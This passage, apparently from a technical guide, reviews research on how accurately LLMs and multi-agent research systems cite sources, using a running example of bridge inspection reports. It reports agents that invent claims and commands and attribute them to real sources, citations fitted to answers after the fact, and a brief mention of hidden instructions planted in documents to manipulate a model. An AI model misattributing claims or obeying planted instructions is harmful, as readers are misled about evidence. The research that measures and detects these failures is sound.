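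Trained this way, Llama 3.1 8B reached an average citation F1 of 72.0, compared with 19.7 for the original version and 65.6 for GPT-4o. Its citations were also shorter, averaging 85 tokens against GPT-4o's 220. On summaries of government reports, GPT-4o scored slightly higher, with 79.8 against 78.5.

Most recent models can attach exact quotations to their claims when instructed to, without training for the task. In the medical test in *Verifiable by Construction*, 11 of 14 models did so for at least 90% of their claims. The other three were small or older models, such as GPT-4.1 mini.

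Asking for citations may also change the summary itself, but the evidence conflicts. In *LongCite*, the quality rating of GPT-4o's summaries of government reports dropped from 61.3 to 46.0 when the model had to cite sentences. Tang and colleagues measured overlap with reference texts across three summary tasks and found a slight improvement with citations, from 19.0 to 20.2. An engineer can test this for a given model by generating the same summary with and without citations and comparing the points covered.

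Some companies now build citation into the interface that programs use to send requests to a model. In one such feature, documented in Anthropic's *Citations*, the interface splits each document into sentences, and the model marks which ones it is citing. The program receives the summary in blocks, each with a list of citations that give the document, the exact words and their position (a page range for PDFs). The interface copies the quoted words from the source, so the model cannot misquote them and the user doesn't pay for them as output.

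Each bridge report's number can go in the document's title field, which the model reads but can't cite. The feature can't cite photographs or scanned pages without extractable text, which could matter for old inspection reports. Anthropic also warns that a response may lack a citation where the user asked for one, so a program should check for lines without citations. At launch, Anthropic (2025) reported that the feature improved recall by up to 15% over most systems customers had built themselves. This is the company's own figure for the largest gain, and the typical gain is unknown.

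### References that do not exist

A model that cites web pages can make up an address. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten commercial systems gave in response to 100 research requests. They counted a link as hallucinated if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no record of it. The archive is incomplete, so some of the pages counted as hallucinated may once have existed. The rate ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent, a version that searches in many steps and writes a long report. Research agents don't always have high rates, since OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5%.

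Gemini's agent gave the most links, 113 per request, and also had the highest rate of hallucinated links.

Rao and colleagues reduced dead links by giving three models a tool that tests whether a link works and letting them correct their own answers. The share fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected. Up to a fifth of the links in the corrected answers remained unclassified because websites blocked the tool or returned unclear responses.

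With a closed set of documents, the check is much simpler. The program keeps a list of the labels in the prompt and rejects any citation that isn't on it. The guide *Citations* (Anthropic, 2024) states that Anthropic's citation feature never returns a citation to a document the user didn't supply.

A retrieval system should check citations against a list of only the reports that the model received. If the search returned 30 of the 100 reports, but not report 57, a citation to report 57 must be wrong because the model can't have read it, even though the report exists. A number picked at random from 1 to 100 would fail this check 70% of the time, but would always pass if the model received all 100 reports. The check also misses citations to a report that the model received but that covers the wrong subject, such as report 50 on paintwork.

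### Claims that join several sources

Reports 28 and 6 together fully support the example sentence, but neither does alone, so a checker that compares the sentence with one report at a time will reject both citations. *LongCite* avoids this by joining all the cited text before judging the statement, and gives half credit if the joined text supports only part of the statement.

The rule for spotting needless citations can go wrong when several reports make the same point. Tang and colleagues count a citation as irrelevant if the statement still has full support without it. Six reports mention ice on the footways, so a line that correctly cites all six would get a precision of zero, because removing any one citation leaves the line fully supported. *LongCite* accepts any citation that supports part of the line, so its rule would count all six as correct.

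For many strong models, partial support is now a more common problem than missing quotations. *Verifiable by Construction* reports how often the models' quotations supported every detail of a claim in answers to 222 questions about four medical guidelines. The last column also includes claims that gained full support when the researchers searched the same guideline sections again for better quotations.

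| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims with full support | Full support after a second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always quoted something relevant, but for about 60% of its claims the quotation supported only part of what the model wrote. Longer claims only partly explained the gap. The second search found the missing support for most of the partly supported claims, so the evidence was usually in the prompt and the model had quoted too little of it. This is a strong argument for a second search even with a good model.

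The model can also make claims joined in one sentence easier to check by placing each citation directly after the words it supports, as in the example sentence. Interfaces don't always do this. In one example from Anthropic, a block of two sentences comes with a list of two quotations, and the reader has to work out which quotation supports which sentence. Asking the model for one finding per line would mostly prevent this.

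Joining two true claims can create a third that no source supports. Suppose the model writes this instead:

> Drainpipes overflow in heavy rain, and the overflow freezes on the footways (reports 6, 28).

Report 28 supports the overflow and report 6 supports the ice, but neither inspector wrote that the ice came from the overflow. Checking only the two halves of the sentence would miss this error. The engineer should check the link separately, starting with report 71, the only one that mentions both faults. If the connection isn't in report 71 either, the engineer should change the wording back to "and standing water freezes".

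Claims about counts also need careful citation. For example, the claim that five inspectors saw pipes overflow needs all five reports as evidence. A program can count those reports more reliably than a model can.

### What the model used

A citation can fully support a claim without showing whether the model used the cited source to write it. For example, the model may have learned in training that narrow drainpipes overflow, written the sentence from memory, and then cited report 28 because it supports the sentence.

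In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and helped cause the model to generate it. This is stricter than the sense in "faithful summary", which requires only support. They use "post-rationalisation" for cases where a model settles on an answer first and then looks for a document to fit. Searching for sources after a sentence is written cannot show what the model used to write it.

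One study tested Command R+, a model that cites while writing, on questions with five retrieved passages each. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to another document that didn't otherwise support the answer, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document for the phrase in 12% of cases when the document was a random one, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

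The abstract describes this as up to 57% of citations, but the figure applies only to these altered documents, not to citations in ordinary answers. The test suggests that the model often cites a document because the right words appear in it, but it doesn't prove that the answers came from memory. The researchers tested only one model, which is now two years old.

Tang and colleagues give a clearer example of a model answering from memory. They inserted the false sentence "Paris is a part of the continent of Antarctica" into a long text and asked which continent Paris is on. Llama 3.1 8B answered "Europe" and cited the passage that put Paris in Antarctica. In another test, models that cited more of the right passages also had higher internal attention to them, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.90. Citations are therefore somewhat related to what a model reads, but attention to a passage is an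 imperfect sign that it influenced the answer.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, measure influence by removing sources and seeing what changes:

1. Split the prompt's documents into sources, which can be sentences or whole reports.
2. Remove a random half or so of the sources, and calculate how likely the model would be to write the same statement from the rest. Repeat this with, say, 32 random selections.
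3. Fit a formula that predicts the likelihood from which sources were present.

The formula is

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where p is the probability of the statement, b is a constant, d is the number of sources, and v is 1 for a source that is present and 0 for one that is not. Each weight w is the estimated influence of one source. If the statement about the overflow has a probability of 0.9 with report 28 and 0.2 without it, the left side falls from 2.2 to −1.4, and report 28 gets a weight of about 3.6. A report on paintwork would get a weight near zero. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to exactly zero, which works because a statement usually depends on only a few sources.

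With Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 mini, 32 selections were enough to match or beat the alternatives, including the models' own attention, on questions and news summaries. But for the 100 bridge reports, 32 selections of about 50,000 tokens each total 1.6 million tokens. The method also requires the probability of a given piece of text, which not every commercial interface provides.

Repeated points cause another problem. If each report counts as one source, a random half of the set will omit all six reports of ice only about once in 64 selections, so 32 selections have just a 40% chance of including such a case. The model can still write the sentence if any of the six remains, so each report may seem to have little influence even though the sentence depends on them as a group. Treating the six as a single source would solve this.

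Most readers of a summary only need the cited document to support the claim. If report 28 describes the overflow, the engineer can order wider pipes without knowing how the model came to write the sentence. Evidence that the model used the document matters when readers can't easily judge support, which Wallat and colleagues expect with complex legal and medical documents. It also matters when someone is testing whether a system relies on its documents or its training, for example before loading revised reports that contradict the old ones.

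It is also useful to find a source that influenced a claim without supporting it, because that source can explain an error. If the summary wrongly gives a pipe width of 57 mm, no source will support it, but removing sources could reveal that the number came from a misread line in report 28. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also planted hidden instructions in documents to manipulate the model's response. Their method ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

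## Summarising in stages and with research agents

As an alternative to a search or one long prompt, a system can divide the summary into smaller jobs. For example, a separate model call can list the drainage findings in each bridge report, and a later call can combine the lists. Each call then has a short prompt, which makes it easier to cite accurately. However, later calls usually receive only the output of earlier ones, so the final call can't restore a finding or report number that was left out along the way.

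### Summarising each document, then merging

Both staged methods that Pratapa and Mitamura tested, merging in groups and updating a running summary, scored below full context. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026), which proposes a way to merge retrieved passages, gives a reason to limit successive merges, since each one may add a hallucination or lose information. If a point survives each merge with probability r, it survives k successive merges with probability r^k. The table assumes that r is 0.98 and follows a point found only in report 1.

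| Way of combining 100 summaries | Merges the point goes through | Chance that it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Update a running summary, report by report | 99 | 14% |
| Merge in pairs until one is left | 7 | 87% |
| Merge in groups of ten, then merge the ten results | 2 | 96% |

Merging ten summaries probably loses more than merging two, so the last row is optimistic. But a point that appears in several reports has several chances to be kept.

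The drainage request needs only one merge, because the findings on that topic are short enough to fit in a single prompt. A summary of the main findings on every subject is harder, because the model first has to pick out the important findings in each report without access to the others. If the prompt contains only report 23, the model may leave out that report's one-line remark about ice on the footways, even though five other inspectors also found ice there.

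### Carrying the source text along

Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tried to limit the damage by passing original text up the hierarchy along with the summaries. They split each long text into pieces of 8,000 tokens and had Llama 3.1 summarise each piece. They selected source text to go with each summary in three ways: using a small model trained to pick out key sentences, running a keyword search with the summary as the query, and keeping the passages the model had cited. At each merge, the model received either the summaries with the selected source text as support, or the selected text alone.

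The researchers tested these methods on 151 US court cases and 194 books. The table shows two scores for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The first compares individual facts in the summary with facts in an expert's summary and combines precision and recall. The second, AlignScore, measures how well the summary agrees with the source.

| Method | Court cases, match with expert | Court cases, match with source | Books, match with expert | Books, match with source |
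|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, text cut to fit | 41.5 | 77.6 | 35.2 | 57.9 |
| Plain merging | 48.2 | 76.3 | 42.2 | 57.8 |
| Merging, with key sentences as support | 49.7 | 79.0 | 45.6 | 58.5 |
| Merging key sentences alone | 42.7 | 79.9 | 23.5 | 59.7 |
| Merging cited passages alone | 40.6 | 85.8 | 21.8 | 78.4 |

Adding key sentences as support brought modest gains over plain merging. Dropping the summaries and merging only source text made the results much worse, especially for books, because the passages described a few events at length and left no room for others. Yet these summaries often scored best when compared with the source, probably because they stayed close to its wording. When Ou and Lapata checked claims about one novel by hand, the ranking followed the expert scores instead. The book supported 73% of the claims from merging with key sentences, 59% from plain merging and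 49% from key sentences alone. The gaps are rough estimates because the check covered only one book.

Plain merging also beat the single prompt here, the opposite of Pratapa and Mitamura's result. The texts averaged more than 130,000 tokens and Llama's window holds 128,000, so the single prompt often lacked part of the text. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about document sets that fit in the window.

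*SPD-RAG* (2026) applies the same idea to sets of documents. It gives each document its own agent, then merges the agents' findings in stages, with source text alongside. For the bridges, the line "Drainpipes overflow in heavy rain (report 28)" would be accompanied by the inspector's own words, "the 75 mm drainpipes overflowed in heavy rain", so the next merge could still recover the width if the first summary left it out.

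### Extracting evidence before writing

Slobodkin and colleagues' method also works in stages, first selecting exact extracts and then writing a sentence from each group. Two inspectors rarely use the same words, so the method can't merge extracts from different reports. Guan therefore rewrites each extract as a short claim that makes sense on its own. If reports 4 and 28 yield the same claim about overflowing pipes, the system keeps one claim with both report numbers. It stores the claim and the exact quotation in separate fields and checks each one, since a rewrite that adds too much context can make a claim impossible to verify.

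Wu (2026) tested a writer of this kind, ClaimWriter, in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*. ClaimWriter extracts facts from the sources, assigns them to an outline based on the request, and drafts each section from the linked facts. Wu used it to replace only the report-writing stage of three existing research systems. Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, and the reports contained 1.2 to 1.7 times as many of the necessary facts, while overall quality stayed about the same. These are large gains for a change to one stage, but Wu designed both the writer and the audit that measured it, so an independent test would be valuable.

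A model can also use notes alongside the full documents. In *Highlight-Then-Summarize*, Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-Flash questions about documents of roughly 15,000 tokens, and it answered 72.6% correctly. When the prompt also contained a 1,000-token summary that the same model had written for the question, accuracy rose to 85.9%. A summary of only 140 tokens didn't help (69.3%). Adding a summary by the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised accuracy to 96.7%, though that summary may simply have contained the answer. The test measured question answering, so it doesn't show whether notes improve coverage in a long summary as much.

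### How research agents divide the work

Research agents add searching to these stages. Hirsch and colleagues studied the three open systems that ranked highest on DeepResearch Bench, a public set of research tasks: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. They differ in detail, but all three divide the work in roughly this way:

1. A planning step breaks the request into questions.
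2. Searchers look for pages and return extracts or summaries of them.
3. Researchers combine the search results into notes with citations.
4. A lead agent, which the researchers call the orchestrator, assembles the final report from the notes.

The lead agent may never see the pages it cites. In MS-Agent, a reporter agent drafts the chapters and the lead agent then edits them.

An agent working on the bridges would search the 100 reports instead of the web. Here is how one claim could change on the way:

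| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Report 28 | the 75 mm drainpipes overflowed in heavy rain |
| Extract | the same words, labelled "report 28" |
| Researcher's note | Drainpipes overflow in heavy rain, and the overflow freezes on the footways (reports 6, 28) |
| Final summary | Overflowing drainpipes cause ice on the footways (report 6) |

The note omits the width of the pipes and adds an unsupported link between the overflow and the ice. The lead agent then drops the citation to report 28. Checking the last sentence against the note would reveal only the missing citation. Somebody has to go back to the reports to discover that neither inspector blamed the ice on the overflow.

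Hirsch and colleagues traced similar cases in AI-Q. In one, a search tool's summary said that a new US Space Force office planned to share tracking data, but none of the retrieved pages mentioned such a plan. The researcher agent repeated the claim with links to real articles, and the lead agent put a milder version in the report with the same links. In another, a researcher agent invented commands for Google's cloud service and cited the official manual. The lead agent left out the commands but kept a general statement that the feature existed, which made the invention harder to notice.

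Merging can also remove disagreement. A note might leave out the two inspectors who would clear the drains only once a year. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) uses a judge model to weigh the evidence on both sides and rate how much repair a claim needs, from 1 for none to 5 for complete replacement. A rating of 2 means the claim needs an addition, such as "although two inspectors recommended once".

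### Error rates at each stage

To find out where such errors begin, Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received. An agent that accurately repeats somebody else's mistake therefore passes. They distinguished four errors:

| Error | Note received | Sentence written |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Standing water freezes on the footways (report 6) | Standing water freezes on the footways and has injured pedestrians (report 6) |
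| Reliance on uncited input | Standing water freezes on the footways | Standing water freezes on the footways (report 6) |
| Uncited output | Standing water freezes on the footways (report 6) | Standing water freezes on the footways |
| Insufficient citations | Drainpipes overflow (report 28). Standing water freezes (report 6) | Drainpipes overflow and standing water freezes (report 28) |

They ran each system on 20 tasks and sampled up to ten sentences per agent from each task, giving 110 to 200 samples per agent. GPT-5 mini judged the samples and matched the human labels 76% of the time. An extract could only count as an error if cutting it from its source had removed context it needed. The table shows the share of samples with an error.

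| Stage | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summary of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summary of all results for a query | 62.0% | – | – |
| Plan | 22.0% | – | – |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's draft | – | 61.6% | – |
| Lead agent's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Steps that handled one page at a time went wrong in 0.9% to 14.9% of samples, while almost every step that combined sources went wrong far more often. This suggests reading the bridge reports one by one and taking particular care when combining them.

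The agents also ran on different models, so the number of sources isn't the only difference between the stages. In AI-Q, a commercial search service wrote the summaries of several pages, the small Nemotron Nano 30B wrote the notes, and GPT-5.2 wrote the report. MS-Agent used GPT-5 nano for page summaries, GPT-5 mini for notes and drafts, and GPT-5 as its lead agent. TrajectoryKit used the small gpt-oss-20b throughout, and its page summaries had errors far more often than GPT-5 nano's did for the same job. Rerunning these systems with one model in every role would separate the effect of the model from that of the stage, but nobody has done this yet.

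### Errors that reached the final report

Many errors in notes never reach the final reports, so Hirsch and colleagues also traced faulty sentences in those reports back to their origin. Of the claims that needed a citation, the cited sources supported 58.7% in AI-Q's reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's.

Error tracing in AI-Q attributed 84.7% of the errors to the lead agent and 14.8% to the researchers, even though the researchers' notes had more than twice the lead agent's error rate. One reason is that the lead agent used only some of the notes. Another is that the tracing starts at the lead agent and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher invented a detail and the lead agent then lost the citation, the error counts only against the lead agent. The share of errors that began with the lead agent is therefore probably lower than 84.7%, but repairs there would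 still affect the most sentences.

Hallucinations made up about 31% of AI-Q's final errors, but only about 11% of MS-Agent's. Most of AI-Q's other errors were lost or incomplete citations. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, whose labels mean nothing to a reader. A program could replace those labels with the sources listed in the notes.

TrajectoryKit had a much worse problem, as 95% of its final errors were hallucinations. Its lead agent often attributed invented statistics to sources that didn't contain them. Even so, its reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's for overall quality on the benchmark.

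### Two repairs

Hirsch and colleagues then made two separate changes to AI-Q and tested each on 50 tasks. The first replaced the researchers' notes with raw extracts from the pages those notes cited. The second added one sentence to the lead agent's instructions, telling it not to use information without citations.

| Version | Support rate | Citation precision | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
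| Original AI-Q | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Raw extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Uncited information barred | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised support by about 5 points without lowering quality. The standard errors of the support rates were 3 to 4 points, so neither gain is certain. But the second change had the expected effect on the errors it targeted, uncited sentences, which fell from 48% to 13% of the lead agent's traced errors. Researchers' share of the remaining final errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%, so better notes would be a sensible next step.

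Both fixes are easy to apply to the bridge reports. The final model call should receive the inspectors' exact words with their report numbers, and a program should first remove any note without a report number. The program can also combine the report numbers when it merges two notes, so the model doesn't have to copy a long list correctly.

### Working links and unsupported claims

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models but evaluated only their finished reports. They gave 14 models web search and asked for cited answers to research questions. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the claim.

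| Model | Links that worked | Pages on topic | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked, but the share that supported the claims they were cited for ranged from 39% to 77%. A working link to a page on the right subject is therefore weak evidence for a claim. The three open models produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of requests.

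The researchers also limited two of the models to different numbers of tool calls, such as searches. Support fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

More than 92% of links still worked at every setting, and just as many pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models confused facts more easily as they gathered more sources. This explanation would fit the results on long prompts and similar documents, but the test doesn't isolate confusion as the cause. An agent that searches more may also write a longer report, with more specific claims that are harder to support.

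### How the scoring affects these figures

The method could make support look lower than it was. An automatic judge made the decisions, and the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of them to calibrate it, but they give no rate of agreement. The judge also had to fail any claim it was uncertain about.

Long pages may have caused some false failures. The topic check used only the first 5,000 characters of a page, or about 1,100 tokens. Onweller and colleagues don't give a limit for the support check. If the same limit applied, any evidence further down the page would have counted as missing.

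A third problem is the rule for matching citations to sentences. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it. Consider this passage from a bridge summary:

> Drainpipes overflow in heavy rain. Standing water freezes on the footways. Crews cannot reach the outlets above the railway without closing the line (report 15).

Report 15 supports only the last sentence, so the passage would score one out of three. If only the sentence with the citation counted, it would score 100%. The program also checked each source separately, so a sentence that only reports 6 and 28 together support could fail both checks.

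These features affect the overall level more clearly than the decline. They would cause a decline only if the agents wrote or searched differently when they had more tool calls. They might, for example, find longer pages or cite once per paragraph. The first row of the table may also be based on very little data, since 78.6% and 80.0% could come from as few as 14 and 5 judgments respectively. The fall for Claude Opus 4.6 from 74% at 10 calls to 58% at 150 is more gradual and doesn't depend on that row.

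The main comparison may also have used fewer than the 130 research questions that Onweller and colleagues describe. Every success rate they report is a multiple of one thirtieth, which fits 30 questions per model much better.

Their support rates aren't directly comparable with those of Hirsch and colleagues, who counted an uncited claim as unsupported if it needed a citation. If a report makes 100 claims, cites sources for 40 of them, and the sources support 30, the support rate is 75% for cited claims but 30% for all claims. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) reports both kinds of figure.

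Human checking wouldn't remove every doubt either. *DeepFact* (2026) tested specialists with PhD-level training on claims whose correct labels the researchers already knew, and without assistance the specialists labelled only 60.8% correctly. Claims in research reports are harder to judge than a line about pipe widths because they often depend on several sources and on specialist knowledge.

### Systems from the second half of 2026

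The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer system in which several agents first agree on a detailed plan. Each researcher then investigates one section and writes it, with citations, instead of handing notes to a separate writer. A program joins the sections, and editing agents remove repetition using only facts and citations already in the draft.

Meituan, the company behind it, tested what each part contributed. Replacing the separate researchers with a single one for the whole report lowered the score from 48.7 to 45.6 on one benchmark and from 79.1 to 78.5 on another. Simplifying the planning lowered both scores more, by about 4 to 5 points each. These scores measure how well a report meets a list of requirements, so they don't show whether writing sections directly preserves more citations.

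According to Meituan's report, the tests in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* showed that an agent can damage earlier content or citations while making a requested revision. One LongCat report still referred readers to "S1.5", a section number from the plan that no longer appeared in the heading.

The same report compares LongCat with commercial research products on expert-written criteria for citation quality. Claude with Opus 5 scored 67.3, LongCat 65.0, ChatGPT with GPT-5.6 Sol 64.4 and Gemini with 3.7 Flash 32.7. These scores don't measure how often the cited pages support the statements. One of the benchmarks includes a test for that, but Meituan didn't report results for it.

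*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on 40 tasks. ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 scored 93 out of 100 for meeting the requirements of the request. The evaluation checks selected claims against their sources when those claims could change a judgment, but it doesn't calculate the share of all claims that have support. In the audit of ClaimWriter, Wu found that strong research systems could omit key evidence and attribute claims to the wrong sources without any change in their scores on this kind of requirements list.
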